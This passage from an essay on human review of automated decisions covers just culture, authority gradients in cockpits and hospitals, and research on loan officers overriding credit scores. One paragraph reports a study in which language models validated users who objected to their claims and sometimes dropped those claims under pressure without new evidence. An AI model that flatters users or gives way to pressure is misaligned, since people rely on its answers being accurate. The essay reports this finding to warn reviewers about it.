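The main objection to these protections is that they could shield careless or prejudiced reviewers. The worry is realistic, because professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences about applicants, and German participants' bias against Italians persisted when they used it. Complete immunity would protect those overrides along with the good ones. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations monitor overrides for bias.

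Aviation's answer to this objection is *just culture*. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, on reporting safety incidents in civil aviation, defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. The idea is that people who expect punishment for every mistake will hide their mistakes, so the organisation cannot learn from them.

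Under just culture, an organisation judges an override by what the reviewer knew and did, not by how the case turned out. Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant after reading a contract for a better-paid job, and the employer then goes bankrupt. The officer made a reasonable decision and should face no penalty if the borrower defaults. An officer who misread the contract may need training. One who keeps rejecting applicants of a particular nationality despite their good scores should face discipline, even if each written reason sounds plausible. The lender has to compare many overrides to detect that pattern, so just culture requires more monitoring than a simple ban on punishment would.

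Reviewers who act in good faith but are usually wrong are difficult cases. Under just culture, an employer would not punish them, but it would not have to leave them in the job. It could retrain them or move them to other work without loss of pay. To stop managers from using such moves as hidden punishment, someone outside the reviewer's team should first check a fair sample of the reviewer's decisions, including those in which the reviewer accepted the automated decision.

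Just culture also leaves the organisation accountable to the people it harms. A hospital can decline to punish a radiologist for an honest mistake and still compensate the patient. Deciding where honest error ends and negligence begins is harder, because a mistake tends to look more obvious after someone has been hurt. Writing down examples of each before an accident happens helps, as does having people other than the reviewer's manager apply them.

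The same standard should apply to reviewers who follow the system. An officer who accepts a wrong score after checking the file has made an honest mistake, while one who had time to open the file but didn't has neglected the job, even if the score was right.

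## Do lessons about speaking up to superiors apply to algorithms?

Protection from punishment removes one reason to stay quiet, but people also keep doubts to themselves because they assume that someone senior knows better. An *authority gradient* is the difference in perceived status that makes a junior person reluctant to contradict a senior one. Airlines and hospitals have spent decades trying to reduce it. Their methods should help a reviewer who has to persuade a manager that a score is wrong. They look much less useful for a reviewer who defers to the score itself, because people seem to defer to machines mostly because they believe the machine is right, and rarely out of fear.

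### How United 173 ran out of fuel

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board when its landing gear dropped with a jolt. The cockpit lights did not confirm that all the wheels had locked. The captain, who had more than five times the first officer's flying hours, kept the aircraft circling near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing.

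The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) reconstructs the conversation from the cockpit recording. At about 5:49 p.m. the gauges showed 5,000 pounds of fuel, and the aircraft burned about 220 pounds a minute, so the engines would stop in less than 23 minutes. The captain then asked for landing figures based on another 15 minutes in the air. "Not enough," the flight engineer replied. "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." The captain still had him tell the company that they would land with 4,000 pounds, although 15 more minutes would leave about 1,700.

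Later, when the aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport, the engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it", meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain said "Okay" and moved on to what to do if the gear collapsed on touchdown. When the first officer warned that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. By the time he requested permission to land, they were 19 miles away. The aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing ten people and seriously injuring 23.

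The NTSB put most of the blame on the captain, who neglected the fuel and did not respond properly to his crew's remarks about it. But it also faulted the other two crew members, who either did not grasp the danger or did not convey it to him. The first officer made only indirect comments until an engine had failed. Neither man converted the gauge reading into a time limit, such as "we have 14 minutes left". The NTSB suggested that a captain's stature can put "subtle pressure on his crew to conform to his way of thinking". It could not establish that this was why they held back, since they may have been as absorbed in the landing gear as he was.

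### What crew resource management changed

After the crash, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to press airlines to train captains in "participative management" and the rest of the crew in assertiveness (FAA, *Accident Board Recommendations*). United began an airline-wide course in 1981, and airlines now call the approach *crew resource management*. The captain still has the final say, but airlines teach listening and voicing doubts as professional skills, and crews divide the work so that someone keeps watching the fuel while others deal with a fault.

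People can take a course on assertiveness without becoming assertive. In an article on a 2009 accident, the Flight Safety Foundation reports that 13 years after the FAA issued guidance, the NTSB was still investigating cases in which one pilot failed to question another. The NTSB saw role-play as the way to get from knowing about assertiveness to practising it, but the first officer's course had included none.

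Captains who don't listen may be a bigger problem than crew members who stay silent. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, someone had voiced a concern in all but two. The recordings show that silence is rarely the whole explanation for an accident, but they can't show how often speaking up works, because a crew that listens in time usually has no accident.

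*Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) examines how crews responded to concerns in 45 transcripts. Good listeners acted on a concern or worked out what it meant, while poor ones dismissed it or engaged only for show. The captain's "Okay" on Flight 173 looks like engagement for show.

### Nurses and an overdose

The most famous experiment on medical hierarchy is more ambiguous than its reputation suggests. In *An Experimental Study of Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses and order 20 mg of a fictitious drug for a patient. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and hospital rules forbade the nurses to act on such an order. Twenty-one of them set out to give the drug. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses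 and 21 nursing students, all but two said they would refuse.

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the nurses who complied with the doctor's order had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The rest never noticed it. Training in speaking up could have helped only the nurses who saw the problem, because the others needed to read the label.

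Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a familiar drug and the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and 16 of 18 nurses refused. Simply Psychology reports one explanation, that nurses who understood what an overdose would do could justify their refusal more easily. The two experiments differed in several ways, so knowledge of the drug may not fully explain the refusals.

Reviewers of automated decisions can fail in the same two ways. A loan officer who never opens the payslip fails to check, which can result from automation bias. One who sees that the income is wrong but lets the refusal stand, assuming the model used information they don't have, is more like the nurses who noticed.

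### Teaching people to challenge a senior

More recent studies use simulated emergencies. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* (2024), senior obstetricians made clinical errors or behaved unprofessionally at five scripted moments. Across 13 simulations with 39 participants, including the obstetricians, junior team members mostly challenged their seniors indirectly. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight trainee obstetricians dealt with a supervisor whose decision endangered a mother and her baby. Some only reported clinical facts, much as the crew of Flight 173 had done, while others selected and framed the facts to sway the supervisor.

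Both studies describe how people challenge a senior, but they are too small to show how often people do. Simulations can also make challenging a senior too easy. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the staff running the exercise wondered whether students spoke up because the actors playing doctors lacked authority.

Under the *two-challenge rule*, a junior person states a concern, states it again if the response is inadequate, and then takes stronger action or goes to someone else. In the version taught to anaesthetists, each challenge combines an observation with a genuine question, such as "Her blood pressure is still falling. What are you planning to do about it?" *Graded wording* adds phrases of rising urgency. Many American hospitals teach "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue", so that colleagues recognise the last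 phrase as a reason to stop.

There is some evidence that this training changes behaviour. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* cites research in which trainee anaesthetists who learned the two-challenge rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations. A simulator is a better test than a questionnaire because people's predictions can be unreliable, as when nurses said they would refuse Hofling's order. But a simulator leaves out some of the things that keep staff quiet on a ward. Cancer staff in the same paper found it exceptionally hard to speak up in front of patients, and the person making the mistake did not always understand their hints.

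Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School shifted attention from the individual to the team. In 1999 she defined *psychological safety* as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. On this view, much of the responsibility for getting people to speak up lies with leaders. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, based on interviews with senior doctors from the obstetric simulations, argues that research has put too much responsibility on juniors and neglected how leaders keep them silent.

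### Fear of the machine, or of the manager

An algorithm has no rank and can't retaliate, and people seem to know this. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, asked people to answer moral dilemmas aloud after hearing answers that most people would reject. Some participants heard those answers from six actors on a video call. Others heard them from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, with or without a short justification. Everyone also answered privately in writing.

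The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and more than the AI that gave none, but its influence seems to have worked differently.

| Source of the answers | Spoken answers that differed from the private ones |
|---|---|
| Six people | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 0.8% |

People facing the group often said one answer and wrote down another, while those who followed the AI usually believed the answer they gave. "What is AI going to do to me?" one participant asked. "A crowd might judge me." If reviewers behave similarly, they won't have many hidden objections to a persuasive machine for psychological safety to reveal. The experiment is a limited model of an office, though, because the six actors posed as equals, the questions had no agreed right answers, and no manager had endorsed the AI.

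Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, also found less fear of machines than of human bosses. They asked 186 people in China to imagine making suggestions to a boss. On a scale from 1 to 9, willingness averaged 7.13 for an algorithmic boss and 6.70 for a human one, and a later experiment linked the difference to perceived fairness and psychological safety. These results measure intentions rather than behavior. The imaginary algorithm had also invited complaints and could hold a conversation, and few credit models do either.

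Disagreeing with an algorithm can also mean disagreeing with the people who introduced it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who used automated systems. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A worker at a chain described someone coming in to check that staff were following the scheduling system. Two bank branch managers, despite their seniority, had few ways to record that a customer's bankruptcy followed a medical event or a natural disaster. Sixteen interviews can't show how common such pressure is, but in several of them it clearly came from colleagues and managers.

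Being watched can make people rely less on AI advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to care how others saw them used AI advice 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found a similar reduction among 450 freelancers when an evaluator could observe their reliance on AI. People presumably adjust to what they think the observer respects. They may override the model too often if their manager regards AI as a crutch, and too rarely if their manager championed the model, although neither experiment tested the second case.

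### When the machine really does know more

A system's reputation, like a captain's rank, is imperfect evidence of good judgement, but some systems' reputations are justified. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) shows why urging trainees to resist such a system could backfire. Clinicians first diagnosed ear images on their own and then saw an AI's recommendation, which differed from their diagnosis in 499 cases.

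| | Accepted the AI's recommendation | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Professors deferred least, as an authority gradient would predict, but junior residents deferred slightly less than senior ones. Knowledge and rank also rise together in a hospital, so the figures can't separate their effects. In the last column, which matters more for training, clinicians who accepted the AI's recommendation reached the right diagnosis 96% of the time, while junior residents who rejected it were right in only one case in six. A course that only made junior residents more willing to reject the AI's recommendations would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

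Aviation mostly avoids this problem because the captain still makes the decision after a challenge. If the first officer is wrong about the fuel, the captain checks the gauge and loses a few seconds. A reviewer who overrides a correct score, however, changes the outcome. The closest equivalent to speaking up is therefore asking for a second look, which an organisation can encourage even among people whose overrides are often wrong.

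*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users should treat an expert system's output as strong evidence and consider it together with everything else they know. During the second look, a reviewer following this principle would give little weight to a vague feeling that the score is wrong and a lot to a relevant fact the system never received.

### Asking a machine to explain itself

When a junior person questions a senior one in a two-challenge exchange, the senior person may give a reason the junior hadn't considered, or may notice a mistake. A conventional credit model can do neither, and will return the same score however often someone objects.

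A language model does reply to objections, but its reply is a poor guide to who is right. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, 2026) put scripted objections such as "That's baseless" to 14 models and collected 32,340 responses. The models kept their original claim in 65% of responses but validated the user in 85%. Even when they apologised, they usually kept the claim. The share of responses that dropped the claim altogether ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

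The objections contained little or no new evidence, so a model that changed its answer was mostly responding to pressure. Objecting more forcefully is therefore a bad way to test a chatbot's answer. A reviewer will learn more by supplying the missing fact and checking whether the new answer follows from it.

### A junior analyst and a trusted score

Suppose a bank's model gives a furniture maker a 2% chance of default and recommends a €200,000 loan. A junior credit analyst learns that the customer that accounts for 60% of the furniture maker's sales has just gone out of business. The analyst's department head chose the model and often praises its record.

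The analyst first checks whether the score reflects the closure. It doesn't, because the model uses last year's accounts. The analyst reruns the model with 60% of the sales removed, and the chance of default rises to 11%. (The numbers are invented.) The analyst can then go to the department head with an observation and a question: "The score is based partly on sales to a customer that closed on Monday. Without them, the risk goes from 2% to 11%. Is there a reason to keep the original figure?"

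This states the consequence of a reading, which the crew of Flight 173 failed to do. If the head replies only that the model has been right for years, the analyst can try once more: "I'm not comfortable approving this until someone has checked the firm's new orders." After a second brush-off, the analyst needs somewhere else to go, such as the risk department. The rule has little force in an office without such a route. If the head has a good answer, for instance that the firm has already signed a replacement contract, the challenge has taken five minutes and the loan can go ahead.

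| Technique | With the department head | With the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation plus question | Can bring out a reason or a mistake | Rerun it with the missing fact |
| Second challenge | May succeed where the first failed | None, as the same inputs give the same score |
| Graded wording | Shows how serious the concern is | None |
| Inviting dissent | The head asks what the model may have missed | None, though the software can ask for the analyst's view first |
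| Going to someone else | The risk department reviews the loan | The risk department reviews the model |

The head can make speaking up easier by asking for the analyst's opinion before giving their own. Using another AI system to raise objections may help less than hoped. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI helpers in groups of junior and senior people. Some juniors felt ignored when the AI voiced their objections anonymously. Juniors generally preferred an AI that raised its own counterarguments, but one participant thought the AI changed neither the pressure on juniors nor the seniors' opinions.

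### How much of the analogy has anyone tested?

The evidence on speaking up is stronger for human superiors than for algorithms. Accident recordings and simulations show juniors hinting at concerns and seniors failing to listen, and the two-challenge rule has changed behaviour, at least in a simulator. The same techniques can reasonably be expected to work on a department head who trusts a score, since the analyst is still talking to a boss, but this is an inference supported by a few interviews.

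The analogy between challenging a superior and challenging an algorithm rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, and the gap between spoken and private answers in the experiment by Venerina and colleagues counts against it. Researchers have started to borrow terms from work on speaking up. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) applies psychological safety to nurses who question or override an AI that ranks patients by urgency. But the outcome it examines is whether nurses intend to use the system, and a nurse who feels safe questioning it may still accept its wrong recommendations.

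No published trial appears to have tested whether training in speaking up helps reviewers catch an algorithm's errors. *U Can't Touch This* (Schmutz, Grande and Sax, 2022) describes a design that would suit the question. Anaesthesia teams worked through the same simulated procedure twice while a doctor deliberately broke hygiene rules, and some teams received training in speaking up between the two runs. A bank could replace the doctor with a credit model that is sometimes wrong, and have a manager endorse the model in half of the sessions. If analysts challenged wrong scores less often when the manager endorsed the model, the bank would know that the manager's authority discouraged challenges. The bank would also have to count challenges to correct scores.

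## What has lending shown about overriding credit scores?

Lenders have used credit scores for decades and eventually find out which of their borrowers repay, so they have a better record of what overrides achieve than most fields do. Their experience suggests that loan officers improve on a score when they know something relevant that isn't in the model, and do harm when they have a personal reason to approve the loan. Such reasons include pay that rises with lending volume, personal ties, and pressure to keep up with colleagues.

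### Cut-offs and who may override them

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender chooses a *cut-off*, lends to applicants at or above it and refuses the rest. A higher cut-off prevents more defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid. An officer who approves someone below the cut-off makes a *low-side override*, and one who refuses someone above it makes a *high-side override*.

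The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, recommended a way to count overrides in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997):

low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ applicants below the cut-off

high-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ applicants above the cut-off

If 5,000 applicants score below the cut-off and officers approve 500 of them, the low-side override rate is 10%. The same 500 loans would be only 2.5% of a bank's 20,000 approvals, so override rates from different lenders may not be comparable.

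The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. *Policy* overrides follow a special rule the bank has made for certain applications. *Informational* overrides are based on a fact the model lacks, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. *Intuitive* overrides are based on a gut feeling. The OCC wanted banks to track the number of overrides of each kind and how well the loans performed, and to phase out any they could not show to be effective.

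Some banks set a band of scores, for example 190 to 210, in which an analyst decided each case, and left those cases out of their override reports. The OCC objected and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off for override analysis. Otherwise, a bank with a wide band could report no overrides while its analysts decided hundreds of cases by judgement.

Supervisors also worried about the number of overrides. *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examination manual, warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off. But a high override rate can also mean that the model is missing something important, and the OCC gave this as a reason to monitor the rate.

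The OCC told banks to set rules on who may override a score and when. One approach is a *delegated lending limit*, under which an officer might approve loans of up to €50,000 alone and need a second signature above that. If the limit is based only on size, an officer could approve dozens of small loans to applicants who scored below the cut-off without anyone else looking at them. The bank can prevent this by requiring a second signature for every low-side override.

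### Testing overrides against repayment

Whether low-side overrides pay off depends on how often the borrowers default and how much each default costs. Let *G* be the lender's profit on a loan that the borrower repays and *L* its loss on a default. A group of loans breaks even when:

default rate = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a repaid loan earns €600 and a default costs €11,400, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 5%. At least 19 out of 20 borrowers approved through overrides must therefore repay for the lender to avoid a loss, so being right in just over half of overrides is not enough.

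Suppose the cut-off is 200. Borrowers who score 200 to 209 default 4% of the time, and the model predicts that 6% of applicants who score 190 to 199 would default. Officers approve 500 of those lower-scoring applicants.

| Default rate among the 500 overrides | Lender's profit | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | €60,000 | Officers found applicants as good as those just above the cut-off |
| 5.5% | −€30,000 | Officers knew something the score didn't, but not enough |
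| 6% | −€60,000 | Officers did no better than picking at random |
| 8% | −€180,000 | Officers did worse than picking at random |

The lender needs both comparisons. Comparing the overrides with the model's prediction shows whether the officers added any information, and comparing them with the loans just above the cut-off shows whether they were as good as the weakest loans the lender already accepts.

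Judging overrides takes time. The OCC noted that a borrower's quality usually doesn't become apparent until 18 to 24 months after the loan. To have an 80% chance of telling a 4% default rate from a 6% one, a lender would need about 1,900 loans in each group it compares. At 500 overrides a year, it would take nearly four years to make that many. The lender can therefore judge its overrides as a whole long before it can judge one officer's. It also has to compare loans on similar terms, since an officer may lend a weak applicant a smaller sum.

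High-side overrides are much harder to test, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay or default on. Developers of scoring models fill this gap with *reject inference*, making assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved. The FDIC's manual explains that lending to them just to improve the model would cost too much.

A lender might be able to afford a small trial limited to high-side overrides, because these applicants passed the score. If it approved a random 100 of them, a 10% default rate would lose it €60,000 and suggest that its officers had been right to refuse, while a 4% rate would earn it €12,000 and suggest that they had been too strict. With so few loans, though, only a large difference would be convincing.

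Even sound refusals mostly turn away people who would have repaid. An applicant with a 10% chance of default is a bad risk for this lender, but nine out of ten such applicants would repay.

One kind of override can also make the other harder to judge. If officers skilfully refuse weak applicants just above the cut-off, the remaining loans there will perform better than they would have if the bank had followed the score alone, and low-side overrides will look worse by comparison. For similar reasons, the FDIC warns that overrides can seriously compromise a bank's checks on the model.

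### How discretionary loans performed in Germany

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) covers more than a million loan applications to German savings banks. Loan officers used their discretion widely, especially for existing customers and applicants of medium credit quality.

Officers' reasons for overriding a score depended on whether the customer had a credit history. For customers without one, many of them young, officers mainly used *soft information*, meaning facts that are hard to put into numbers. For customers with a history, they mainly used hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line. An override can therefore reflect a different reading of facts the bank already has.

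Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. If the rules would have refused those borrowers as too risky, the officers let the banks lend to more people without a noticeable rise in risk, although they did not make the average loan safer.

Counting approvals and refusals can miss much of a loan officer's influence. *Rules versus discretion in loan rate setting* (2011) found that lenders to businesses used discretion widely when setting interest rates but little when deciding whether to lend. An override report should therefore include changes to the price and size of a loan.

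### A randomised test in trade credit

The best evidence for discretion comes from trade credit, where suppliers let business customers pay later. In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company whose model gave suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. They randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's figures.

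The suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. They mostly moved credit between customers without lending more overall. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more, so on average the adjustments contained useful information.

The improvement came entirely from very opaque private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. This fits the idea that people add most where the model has the least data. It also suggests that their advantage shrinks as models gain new sources of data, and today's models can use far more than the model in the study could.

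When suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risk but a larger increase in orders. They may have accepted the risk deliberately, because the model predicted late payment and did not account for future sales. An auditor who judged these overrides only by late payments would call them mistakes.

The experiment was fairly short, and it could only compare more discretion with less, because the suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendations. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the model.

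### Where machines did better

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of lending with the opposite result. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that machines outperformed human underwriters on car loans. The underwriters had an incentive to charge too little to win the customer, and they were worse at handling hard information in complex cases. Liu (2022) found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender, partly because the officers used less information and gave too much weight to the most striking parts of it.

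Both studies compared a machine with people, so they don't directly show what happens when a person can override a machine. An officer who prices car loans badly without help might do better after seeing the model's price, or might still undercut it to win the sale. But the studies suggest distrusting overrides that merely reweigh complicated hard data and those that help the officer close a deal.

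### A Chinese lender that brought its loan officers back

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang province. It relied on loan officers until 2020, then used an AI to decide every application, and brought officers back in mid-2023. A new 24% cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and competition was pushing the lender towards businesses that might be harder for an AI to assess.

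For each application, the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then assigns the case to an officer at random, which prevents officers from picking the easy ones. The officer usually meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague who took the application. The officer then makes the final decision and records the reasons.

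Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated average profit | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, so officers were doing far more than correcting an occasional mistake. This figure is not the low-side override rate, which can't be calculated from the lender's records because the OCC's formula requires the number of refused applicants and Chinese privacy rules stop the lender from keeping records of them.

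On average, the officers' decisions earned more than the AI's recommendations would have, by an estimated 0.209% of the amount lent. But they reduced the profit on about 43% of loans, and the worst decisions lost far more than the typical good one gained. The profit figures leave out the officers' pay.

The average gain depends heavily on how much customers would have borrowed under the AI's terms. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that the customer would have borrowed half as much with half the limit, so the lender would have made 3,491 yuan under the AI's terms.

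However, the customer could have borrowed the same 100,000 yuan within the AI's limit. The lender would have made about 6,982 yuan at the AI's higher rate, so the officer's lower rate would have cost it about 1,050 yuan. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowing rises almost in proportion to the limit. But officers may give higher limits to customers who want to borrow more, so the limit may not cause all of the extra borrowing.

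Their calculation also assumes that customers would have defaulted just as often under the AI's terms, so it gives the AI little credit when it would have refused someone who later defaulted. Permanent losses were rare, though, partly because the lender pursued debts hard, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives. The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that officers could add value, but weak evidence of how much.

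### Soft information, personal ties and fatigue

The officers' estimated contribution varied with the circumstances of the loan, and this variation is more informative than the average. The table shows the contribution in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
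| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Borrower came from the officer's home province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
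| Application came through staff in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

The first five rows give examples of soft information. One officer wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now finished. The data given to an AI might show the rising debt without this explanation.

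A shared home province was associated with a loss almost five times as large as the average gain. Favouritism is the most likely explanation, even though officers might have had better local knowledge in these cases. The lender also encouraged rivalry by showing each officer's progress on a large screen in a meeting room, and officers who were behind their colleagues made less profitable changes. The loss in remote areas may have occurred because officers rarely visited the staff who prepared applications there.

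The figures for busy hours and holidays are consistent with fatigue, but they don't measure it directly. Applicants at ten in the morning may also differ from those at two in the afternoon, although comparing each officer's decision with the AI's recommendation for the same loan accounts for some of that difference.

Chen and colleagues' interpretation of two other rows as signs of algorithm aversion is less convincing. Officers may handle borrowers with several loans badly because these cases are complicated, even if they have nothing against the AI. Asking for a document that the AI has processed may be a sensible check for data-entry errors, and the loss linked to these requests became statistically insignificant when Chen and colleagues considered all the factors together.

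Together, these factors explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions. A lender can use them to help design the job, but not to judge whether a particular override is good.

### What happened when defaults began to count

Before July 2024, the lender did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. From July 1, it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, some problems shrank and others grew.

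| Circumstance | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Same home province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Behind colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Officers seem to have made better use of soft information once defaults affected their evaluation. The losses linked to home province and remote areas became too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because officers became less willing to do favours or to trust a colleague's paperwork.

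But the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation, so officers who had fallen behind had a reason to hurry. Careful decisions also take more effort, which may be why the busiest hours became a problem only in the second half of the year. Officers who worry about defaults may also rely more on their own judgement, even in complicated cases that the AI handles better.

The new evaluation may not have caused all of this. The departments that approved loans and found customers had shared a boss, but the lender separated them at about the same time, which could also have reduced the pressure to do favours for the sales side. The study had no comparison group, and it excluded loans with borrowing that had not yet fallen due, which probably removed more later loans than earlier ones. The results support counting defaults in evaluations, but the lender would also have needed to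 relax the approval target and protect officers' time.

### Paying officers for volume

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied the opposite change. In 2005, a large American bank wanted its small-business loan officers in New England to bring in more customers, so it moved about half of them from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. The bonus formula gave half its weight to the value of their loans and a quarter each to the number of loans and the speed of their decisions.

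The bank chose the officers according to which of two personnel systems, left over from a merger, held their records. The choice wasn't random, but the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike the year before. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and over 130 officers.

The officers with the bonus made 31% more new loans, and their loans were 15% larger. Defaults rose by 24%, enough to raise a default rate from 4% to about 5%. Yet the approved borrowers looked no worse on paper, and Agarwal and Ben-David found no increase in applications. They conclude that officers had started to ignore unfavourable soft information, approving people with good figures whose interviews should have raised doubts. They infer this from the defaults, because they could not observe what officers learned in the interviews.

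Defaults rose even though the bank had several safeguards. A branch committee, usually the manager and one loan officer, made each credit decision, and the manager's pay depended on how those decisions turned out. Risk staff monitored overrides, and officers lost their bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. A second approver probably helps little when the first controls what the second is told, and a file that omits bad news can pass a review.

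The bonus also damaged the bank's ability to predict defaults. External credit scores stopped predicting defaults among loans made by officers with the bonus, though they still did so among the other officers' loans. The problem was concentrated in loans of unusual size, where the bank's past data was of little help. A bank in this position might respond to the failing score by giving officers more discretion, even though their incentives had caused the failure.

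### Getting round a ban on overrides

A bank could forbid overrides altogether, as one large European bank did for consumer loans. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) shows how the bank's loan officers got round the ban. They could not approve an applicant the system had rejected, but they could change the data and ask for a new score.

Officers requested 442,255 scores for 242,011 applications between 2008 and 2010, or 1.83 per application. They were more likely to request another score when the first fell just short of the cut-off. After the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, they made the extra requests around the new one instead. The bank left their sales targets unchanged, although fewer customers now qualified. Their bonuses, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the loans they made, not on whether those loans defaulted.

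In one case, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan for a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was one step too low for approval. The officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail, put the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan.

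Many new attempts must have been honest corrections, but the defaults suggest that many were not. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15% rise in the default rate. Defaults were also more common when officers made attempts in quick succession, which left less time to obtain a new document. Officers made more attempts if they were experienced or had recently struggled to make loans.

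The bank's official records kept only the final attempt, so a manager would have seen no overrides and only borrowers who had passed. The Polish counsellors who ticked a false answer for a homeless client left a similarly misleading record, though for a kinder reason. A lender can catch false entries by storing every attempt and checking the documents whenever a changed figure turns a refusal into an approval. It should also keep an official override, so that an officer with a good reason to overrule the score can do so openly.

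### Discrimination through exceptions

Overrides can also lead to unequal treatment. American law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion and national origin. A lender that relies only on scores treats applicants with the same score alike, though the score itself may be unfair. If loan officers can make exceptions, they may make them more readily for some groups than for others.

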